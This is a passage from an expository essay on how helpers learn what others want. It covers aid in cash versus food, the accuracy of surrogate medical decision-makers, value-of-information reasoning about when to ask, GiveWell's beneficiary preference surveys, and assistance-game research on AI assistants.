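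But the donor's advantage may lie in what he knows rather than what he gives. *Food transfers, cash transfers, behavior change communication and child nutrition* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and Roy, 2025) reports two trials in Bangladesh, each lasting two years. Mothers received monthly cash, food worth the same amount, or a mixture, and some were also taught about nutrition. Cash with teaching raised children's height for their age by a quarter of a standard deviation, a large effect for such a programme. Food with teaching didn't improve growth, and neither did cash or food alone. The parents apparently used the money better once they knew more, just as the woman who asked for the broken cup would choose differently if somebody told her about the hole.

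McIntosh and Zeitlin cite work by Kalle Hirvonen and John Hoddinott, who found that poor households in remote places may prefer food to cash, because money is of little use when shops are far away or empty. Cash can also push up food prices where traders can't bring in more supplies, which hurts neighbours who received nothing.

For most purposes, the differences between forms of aid are fairly small. 3ie's *How do cash transfers compare to food distribution in humanitarian emergencies?* (2020) reports that cash, vouchers and food improved households' access to food by about the same amount, and that cash was the cheapest to deliver. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Evidence at Your Fingertips Cash Transfer Modality* (2024) finds that the evidence generally favours cash, but says that differences in places, programmes and aims make it hard to call any one form of aid the best.

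The form of aid can also matter for reasons unrelated to people's preferences. *Food vs. Food Stamps*, a study of 105 Indonesian districts, found that the intended households received 45 per cent more assistance when vouchers for rice and eggs replaced deliveries of subsidised rice, because officials had been spreading the rice among many other people. A trial that only compared families given rice with families given vouchers might have mistaken the effect of receiving more aid for evidence about rice itself.

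### Deciding for patients

Relatives often have to decide whether a patient who can't speak for herself would want treatment. To test their accuracy, researchers ask people who can still speak for themselves whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation, such as resuscitation after a severe stroke. They separately ask each person's surrogate what that person would want, and count how often the answers match.

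David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 situations. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time.

When there are only two possible answers, random guessing is right half the time, but always giving the most common answer is a better baseline for judging surrogates. If 70 per cent of people would refuse resuscitation in some situation, a stranger who always says "refuse" will be right 70 per cent of the time, more often than the average surrogate.

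Surrogates seem to rely heavily on their own wishes. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues reported in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted. The deciders in Cologne who restricted other people's payments made a similar mistake.

The 68 per cent figure is based on patients' answers about imagined illnesses, and they might choose differently when really ill. Their answers also change. In 2014, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues reviewed 24 studies that had asked people more than once about treatment at the end of life. In 17 of them, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Since patients don't always give the same answer twice, we can't expect surrogates to match their answers every time. The figure also counts every mistake equally, although wrongly refusing treatment that would have returned someone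 to her ordinary life is usually worse than wrongly allowing a short course of antibiotics.

Doctors can misjudge what patients want even when the patients are able to tell them. Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn called this a "silent misdiagnosis" in a 2012 article, because the doctor identifies the disease correctly but mistakes what the patient wants done about it. In one example, doctors believed that 71 per cent of women with breast cancer would count keeping the breast among their top priorities, but only 7 per cent of patients did. Doctors also thought that 96 per cent of those considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59 per cent of the patients did.

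These numbers compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with patients' survey answers. A doctor with the wrong belief could still ask his patient what she wants and treat her accordingly, and patients may care about things they leave off a list of top priorities. But an error of 64 percentage points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and a doctor who trusted his impression would recommend the wrong operation to many of his patients.

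Patients can also be mistaken about what they would prefer if they knew more. Mulley and colleagues mention a study of men with benign prostate disease, in which 40 per cent fewer wanted surgery after learning about the risk to their sex lives. A doctor who correctly guessed what a patient would ask for before he learned of this risk might still have given him an operation he would regret.

### Predicting a patient's choice by computer

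If a stranger who knows what most people want can predict a patient's choices as well as a relative can, a computer might do better than both. In 2007 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a simple rule that assumes a patient wants life-saving treatment whenever it offers at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In a preliminary analysis, the rule and the surrogates in the same studies were each right about 78 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use large surveys to work out how preferences vary with characteristics such as age, sex and religion, and then estimate what a particular patient would choose.

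In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed predicting a patient's choice from what she had said and done. Their personalised predictor would be a language model, a program that learns to continue text, trained on documents such as her emails and medical records.

Early tests of using language models to recommend treatment based on patients' values are encouraging but don't yet settle whether it would work. Victoria Nolan and colleagues (2024) invented 50 patients who couldn't decide for themselves, gave each several possible sets of values, and had language models recommend treatment. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.58 out of 5 for how well they reflected the patients' values. Because the patients were imaginary, the researchers couldn't compare the recommendations with real patients' choices.

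Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, and the comparison allows for people changing their minds. But the questions were about social attitudes, and the model had a long interview to work from. An unconscious patient may never have given such an interview, and her emails may contain a lot about her job but nothing about ventilators.

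The main objection to such predictors is that an accurate prediction may still fail to respect the patient. A survey might show that 80 per cent of women of her age and religion would refuse a ventilator, but she could have thought about it and disagreed. If doctors act on the survey, they treat her as a member of a group and ignore her own reasons. The objection is weaker against a model trained on her own writing, since that draws on things she thought. But on Groll's account, neither kind of prediction has the authority to settle the matter, because neither is her own decision.

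Defenders can reply that a surrogate's guess isn't the patient's decision either, and that the surrogate may be less accurate. This seems fair when the surrogate is whichever relative the hospital could reach. It is weaker when the patient chose the surrogate herself, because she may have wanted that person to decide, not just predict. Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) analysed two groups of patients who were seriously ill or very old. In one group 71 per cent, and in the other 78 per cent, wanted their family and doctor to make decisions about resuscitation rather than follow the patient's own stated wishes. For these people, even a perfect predictor of treatment preferences would leave out the preference that mattered most, which was about who should decide, unless it was designed to include it.

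### Whether closeness helps

In Waldfogel's survey, givers who knew the students well apparently guessed better. Friends and parents wasted much less than aunts and grandparents did. However, givers closer in age to the students also did better, so some of the advantage may have come from sharing their tastes rather than knowing them well.

Closeness can also encourage people to ignore what they have been told. In *Ask And You Shall Not Receive*, Ward and Susan Broniarczyk studied how givers use gift registries. Ward explains in McCombs School of Business' *Why Your Close Friends Don't Buy You What You Want* that close friends were more likely than distant ones to buy something that wasn't on the list, because they wanted to show how well they knew the recipient. Recipients were more satisfied with the presents from distant friends, who had bought what was on the list.

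Another experiment by Eyal and colleagues compared how well people predicted the answers of a romantic partner or a stranger they had just met, and how well they thought they had done. There were 21 statements, and random guessing would get 3 right on average. Among participants free to use any method, those predicting a stranger's answers got 3.4 right and thought they had got 8.3. Those predicting their partner's answers got 4.6 right and thought they had got 13.4, so they were right about one more time than the other group but estimated their score about five points higher.

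Couples were better at predicting which activities their partners liked than what opinions they held. For activities such as tennis or washing up, the correlation between predictions and answers was about 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For opinions, it was between 0.33 and 0.50. A wife has seen her husband play tennis many times, but may never have heard what he thinks about living abroad for a year. Eyal and colleagues also mention a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed that their partner agreed with them about everything. The same assumption would have helped the grandparents in Waldfogel's survey much less.

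Patients' medical preferences are among the hardest to guess. A husband has usually never seen his wife choose between a ventilator and death, and his own wishes may be a poor guide to hers. In the 2006 review, surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than others, and neither were surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand.

Peter Ditto and colleagues tested such conversations in a 2001 randomised trial with 401 patients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. Some surrogates read a document in which the patient had set out her wishes or values, and some of these also discussed it with her. The surrogates then predicted the patients' choices about four treatments in nine situations. Neither the documents nor the discussions made the predictions significantly more accurate. But when the patient hadn't written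 such a document before, the discussion made both feel that the surrogate understood her better.

This looks inconsistent with the experiment in which asking a partner nearly doubled the number of correct answers. The results may differ because of what people asked. The couples in that experiment discussed the same statements they were about to predict, and did no better on the ones they skipped. A patient may tell her husband that she values her independence without saying whether she would want antibiotics for pneumonia after a stroke, and he may still feel that he now knows.

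## When a helper needs to ask

Helpers often guess wrong, but that doesn't mean they should always ask. Asking takes time, and many wrong guesses do little harm. A helper can decide by working out the *value of information*, which here is what he can expect to gain by learning the recipient's preference before he acts. It is the expected benefit if he acts after hearing her answer, minus the expected benefit of the best thing he could do without it:

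V = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x) max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a) | x] − max<sub>a</sub> E[U(a)]

Here *x* is an answer she might give, *a* is something he might do, and U(*a*) is how good that would be for her. Asking is worthwhile when V is greater than the burden of asking, which includes her trouble as well as his.

Suppose a host thinks there is a 0.6 probability that his guest prefers coffee and a 0.4 probability that she prefers tea. The right drink is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth 4, and asking subtracts 1. If he guesses, he should pour coffee, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If he asks, he will pour the right drink, for a value of 10 − 1 = 9. The value of information is 10 − 7.6 = 2.4, which is more than the 1 lost by asking, so he should ask.

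If he were 95 per cent sure that she prefers coffee, pouring it would be worth 9.7, so he should pour it without asking. With these numbers, he should stop asking once his confidence passes five sixths, or about 83 per cent.

Now suppose the wrong drink would trigger an allergy, an outcome worth −1,000. Even if he is 99 per cent sure she wants coffee, pouring it is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, while asking is still worth 9. He would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure for pouring to be better. If he could also give her water, which is safe and worth 6 to her, asking would still be the best choice, but its advantage over the next best option would fall from 9.1 to 3.

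Asking someone what she wants is useful only if her answer could change what the helper does. In *Survey Delivery Units* (2026), GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, reasons this way about paying for field surveys. It expects most surveys to confirm what it already believes and a few to overturn it. One survey found that a water treatment programme had led to much less chlorination than the programme's own monitoring indicated. GiveWell cut its estimate of how much good the 65-million-dollar programme did per dollar from about seven times its benchmark to about two. Moving the money to programmes at six times the benchmark would do as much additional good as spending (6 − 2) × 65 = 260 million dollars at the benchmark. One such discovery would therefore justify 20 million dollars of surveys 13 times over. These surveys mostly check facts, but the same reasoning applies to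 asking about preferences.

### Cases where a guess won't do

The rule suggests that explicit communication matters most in certain cases, such as when tastes vary. In the first version of the drink example, the value of information is 3 if the guest is equally likely to prefer either drink, but only 0.3 if the host is 95 per cent sure which one the guest prefers. This is why a man can throw a rope to a drowning stranger without asking what she wants, but needs to ask before choosing a novel for her.

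A recipient may also know facts that the helper can't observe. She may already own the novel he plans to give her, or have quarrelled with the friend he means to invite to her party. He could watch her for weeks and never find out, if nothing she does in that time depends on those facts. He may not know which question to ask. A host who asks "Coffee or tea?" won't learn that his guest can't drink milk, so he would do better to ask whether she has to avoid anything.

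Grave mistakes call for a question even when they are unlikely, as with the allergy. A helper has less need to ask when he can undo a mistake. Suppose the host can replace a wrong drink, and doing so lowers the value of the outcome from 10 to 8. Pouring coffee at 60 per cent confidence is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than asking, so he can pour it and let the guest correct him. A man clearing his mother's flat while she is in hospital has more reason to ask before burning her letters than before removing a chair, because he can put the chair back.

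Finally, a helper may know everything a person values and still not know how they would trade one thing for another. A woman looking for a flat for her father finds one near her and another near his friends. She knows he wants to be close to both, but not how much closeness to one he would give up for the other. She can't learn much from what other fathers in this position choose, since their choices vary. But she can help him without knowing his whole utility function, by describing the two flats and asking which he would rather live in.

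Serious medical decisions often have all four features, and holding a door for someone usually has none. The rule covers only questions a helper asks to learn something, not requests for permission.

People can describe a problem in detail without saying what they want done about it. A woman who complains about her manager may want advice or may just want someone to listen. In a post on LessWrong, benkuhn writes that the common advice to "just listen" used to seem silly. The writer wanted results from complaining, but noticed that listening to other people usually worked better than advising them, and concluded that they must be different. The writer later came to think that good listeners are curious, and that repeating people's words back to them, as some books recommend, only imitates that curiosity.

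That is one person's experience, but it fits the rule quite well. A curious listener learns what the other person wants, and he can still give advice ten minutes later. If he starts with advice she didn't want, he can't take it back. He could also ask whether she would like suggestions, which takes little effort.

### Asking people how to divide help

A charity with millions of possible recipients can't ask each of them what they prefer. GiveWell has to decide whether 3,000 dollars would do more good by roughly doubling the yearly consumption of three very poor households or by preventing one death from malaria. For years it relied on its staff's judgements about such trade-offs. It then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people similar to those it tries to help, according to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019). GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary preferences survey*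 (2019) reports a grant of 474,374 dollars for the survey.

Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* that interviewers spoke to 1,820 people from poor households in Kenya and Ghana. On average, they consumed about $329 worth of goods a year, and fewer than half could read and write.

In some questions, the interviewer described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would reduce this to 15. Respondents said how much they would pay for the medicine, in instalments if they liked. The average was about $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. Dividing these amounts by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives about $41,000 and $34,000 for each death prevented.

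Respondents also chose between programmes for their community. For example, programme A saves six young children and gives 1,000 dollars each to five families, while programme B saves five children and gives 1,000 dollars each to ten families. Someone who picks A values saving one more child above giving 5,000 dollars to other families. If respondents kept choosing to save the extra child, the interviewer offered many more cash payments. Fifty-four per cent switched to cash at some point and 8 per cent always chose it. The other 38 per cent always chose to save the extra child, even when the cash came to 10 million dollars.

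IDinsight converted the answers into the units GiveWell uses, in which doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1.

| Source of the values | Preventing the death of a child under five | Preventing the death of someone older |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's own values, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| Paying to reduce a risk | 143 | 118 |
| Choosing between programmes | 318 | 167 |

With both methods, respondents valued preventing deaths more than GiveWell's staff had. They also gave young children priority over older people, which the staff had not done.

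The two kinds of question measure different things, though. A woman who says what she would pay for medicine is describing a trade-off in her own life. If she chooses a programme for her village, she may also be thinking about fairness or what a good leader would do. Desdemona's helper had a similar difficulty when he needed to know how much cake she wanted and she told him how she would divide it.

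### Why the answers are hard to use

The questions about risk were difficult. When interviewers asked whether a risk of 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was larger, only about 34 per cent of respondents answered correctly, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. IDinsight's main estimates from these questions exclude the 37 per cent who failed at least one of four checks of their understanding.

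Respondents also gave too little weight to the size of the risk. In an early pilot, making the medicine 30 times as effective only about doubled what people would pay. Since the method divides the payment by the reduction in risk, a researcher who asked about the stronger medicine would have valued a life at about a fifteenth of the figure for the weaker one.

Redfern and colleagues also found an effect of comparison. Respondents who valued two medicines, one twice as effective as the other, would pay 1.9 times as much for the better one on average. The researchers varied which medicine came first. Respondents who saw the better medicine first offered only about 1.5 times as much for it as others offered for the weaker one when it came first. People may have realised how much better the more effective medicine was only when they could compare the two.

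The programme questions were easier to understand, but the answers, taken literally, implied that saving someone over 40 had negative value. In longer interviews, people explained why they would save children first, but nobody said that older people's lives were bad for the community. Redfern and colleagues think the negative number just reflects how strongly people favoured the young.

The people who never chose cash are the hardest to interpret, because they gave the interviewer the same answer for different reasons. Some said that life was sacred and could not be compared with money. Others doubted that the cash would reach the right families or that the families would spend it well. GiveWell also suspects that some were afraid of seeming callous, partly because poor people often pay very little for preventive medicine in practice (though they may underestimate how well it works). A helper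 would want to treat these people differently. He can learn what someone values from her sincere belief that life is sacred, and how she sees the facts from her distrust of cash payments, but he learns little about either from an answer she gave to avoid seeming callous.

They also greatly affected the results. Fifty-two per cent of respondents in Ghana never chose cash, compared with 24 per cent in Kenya. The estimate of the value of a child's life was far higher in Ghana, but it was extremely imprecise.

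After the survey, GiveWell raised its values for preventing a child's death and an adult's death to 100 each. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they would value deaths at different ages, and adjusted the figures accordingly. GiveWell (2025) now values preventing the death of a five-year-old at 134, a newborn at 84, a forty-year-old at 86 and someone over 80 at 12. It calls this approach unsatisfactory and says it plans to revisit it. Elsewhere, GiveWell says it doesn't believe the survey revealed a credible set of preferences. The survey answers pushed GiveWell towards saving lives, particularly children's, but they don't determine its current values.

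In January 2025, GiveWell gave IDinsight another 299,083 dollars, mostly to test better ways of asking people about their preferences. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* (2025) records a forecast of a 15 per cent chance that a new full survey, if funded, would change the estimated value of a young child's life relative to a year of doubled consumption by more than half. That chance might justify the cost. Suppose such a change would move 50 million dollars to programmes that do a fifth more good. The improvement would be worth 10 million dollars, and a 15 per cent chance of it would be worth 1.5 million, about three times what the 2019 survey cost.

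This assumes that the new answers would be closer to what people really want. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the pilots, in Kenya and India, gave little reason to think so. Interviewers asked people to explain the questions back, gave them time to think, and warned them that people often answer imaginary questions differently from real ones. None of this made the answers more consistent. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash payments would outweigh one more child's life. Nearly everyone refused to choose cash over a young woman's access to family planning. IDinsight concluded that the 2019 questions about paying to reduce a risk were still the best available for comparing lives with income, and suggested that future researchers let people discuss such choices in groups. According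 to IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power*, GiveWell is preparing to collect more answers in later surveys.

### What asking can't find out

Few people have worked out how many cash payments are worth as much as a child's life, so most have to decide on the spot when asked. Psychologists call preferences formed this way *constructed*, and the wording of the question can affect them.

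In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. A helper would give these people the safer bet after asking "Which would you like?" but the riskier one after asking "How much is each worth to you?"

Wording affects more serious choices too. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. When the researchers said how many patients survived (for example, 90 of every 100 who had surgery), 18 per cent chose radiation. When they gave the same results as deaths (10 of every 100 who had surgery), 44 per cent chose radiation.

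A doctor can guard against this by describing the results both ways. If the patient gives the same answer both times, he has good reason to trust it. If her answers differ, he can point this out and let her think. She may then form a settled preference she didn't have when he first asked. She may also stay undecided, in which case no further question will reveal what she prefers, but the decision is still hers.

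Other people have a settled preference but are mistaken about what would satisfy it, like the woman who asked for the cup with a hole in it. The helper should tell her what he knows before he asks.

Politeness can make asking worse than guessing. Suppose the host already has a pot of coffee on the stove when he asks what his guest would like. She will say so if she prefers coffee, but if she prefers tea, there is an even chance that she will ask for coffee anyway to save him trouble. He will then pour the right drink with a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 7.8, barely more than the 7.6 he would get by guessing. If three quarters of tea drinkers would be this polite, asking is worth only 7.2, and he should just pour the coffee. He would do better still to hide the pot before asking, or to say that he is making both.

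Questions can also be a burden. "Let me know if there's anything I can do" leaves a newly bereaved woman to think of a task, judge whether it is too much to ask, and then ask for it. If a neighbour instead says "I'm cooking on Thursday, shall I bring you some?", she only has to say yes or no. He learns less from her answer than he would from a full list of her needs, but she is much more likely to answer.

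### Watching, asking and acting together

Suppose the host's guest will visit ten times instead of once, and her taste won't change. He is 95 per cent sure that she prefers coffee. If he asks on the first visit, the ten drinks are worth 10 × 10 − 1 = 99. If he always pours coffee and never learns anything, they are worth 97 on average. He should therefore ask, although he shouldn't for a single visit. But if he can tell from her face whether he guessed right, he can pour coffee the first time and switch later if he was wrong. That is worth 9.7 + 9 × 10 = 99.7 on average, which is better than asking. If he were only 60 per cent sure, the same approach would be worth 97.6, and he should ask.

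He can't decide whether to ask, then, without considering what he would learn by acting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general model of this problem, which computer scientists now call an *assistance game*. It has two players, a person and a robot. Each sees the state of the world *s* and chooses an action, *a*<sup>H</sup> for the person and *a*<sup>R</sup> for the robot. Both then receive the same reward,

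R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ)

where θ (theta) stands for what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward over the whole game, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

The robot's goal is to maximize the person's reward, so it doesn't adopt her desires as its own. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her, not to want some itself. It has no separate goal of gathering information either. Asking a question is an action like any other in this model, so the robot should ask what a button on the coffee machine does only if the answer is likely to improve her coffee enough to make up for the interruption.

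In the model, the person also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she values staples slightly more. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gets 1 instead of 1.02, but a robot that understands what she is doing will make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45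 and 0.55.

But the robot has to know that she is teaching. If it assumes she always does what is best for her at that moment, it will misread her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what an assistant learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem about inferring preferences from behaviour. The assistance game doesn't solve it, but it gives both players a reason to make her behaviour easier to interpret.

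The original game also assumes that the person knows what she wants and that her preferences don't change. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets θ change from one round to the next, but she still knows its value in each round. Someone who forms her preferences while answering doesn't fit either version very well.

Although the game uses numerical rewards, θ needn't describe everything a person cares about. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), it represents a single house. The assistant helps a player build the house in the video game Minecraft, but can't see the blueprint the player is following. There were more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. Some tasks, such as digging out the foundations once the player had outlined them, required hardly any knowledge of the blueprint, but the assistant needed to know much more to add the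 final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first used a standard training method, in which assistants gained a point for each correct block and lost one for each wrong block. Since early guesses were usually wrong, the assistants learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then trained an assistant to predict the house and the player's next actions, and to use these predictions to plan. In simulations it built about 26 per cent of the house, and the simulated player needed 179 actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3 per cent.

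People who built the same house with different assistants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how the new assistant responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. But it could only move, place blocks, break them or wait, so it could not ask questions. The experiment tests how well an assistant can combine inferring what a player wants with acting on it, in a game where a wrong block is easy to remove.

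Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots discourages them from asking questions, because people rate each reply separately and a question doesn't look like much help by itself. In 2025 Shirley Wu and colleagues tried to correct this with a system called CollabLLM. They simulated how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, and rewarded the chatbot for replies, including questions, that eventually led to a good result. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with a chatbot's help, those using CollabLLM were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time. The training may also have changed the chatbot's replies in other ways, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from asking questions.

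A chatbot that asks too much can be as tiresome as one that guesses. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) deals with assistants that make proposals and learn from the person's response. Its method accounts for both what the response would reveal and how much effort the person would need to evaluate the proposal. Such an assistant has the same reason as the bereaved woman's neighbour to offer something the person can easily accept or refuse.
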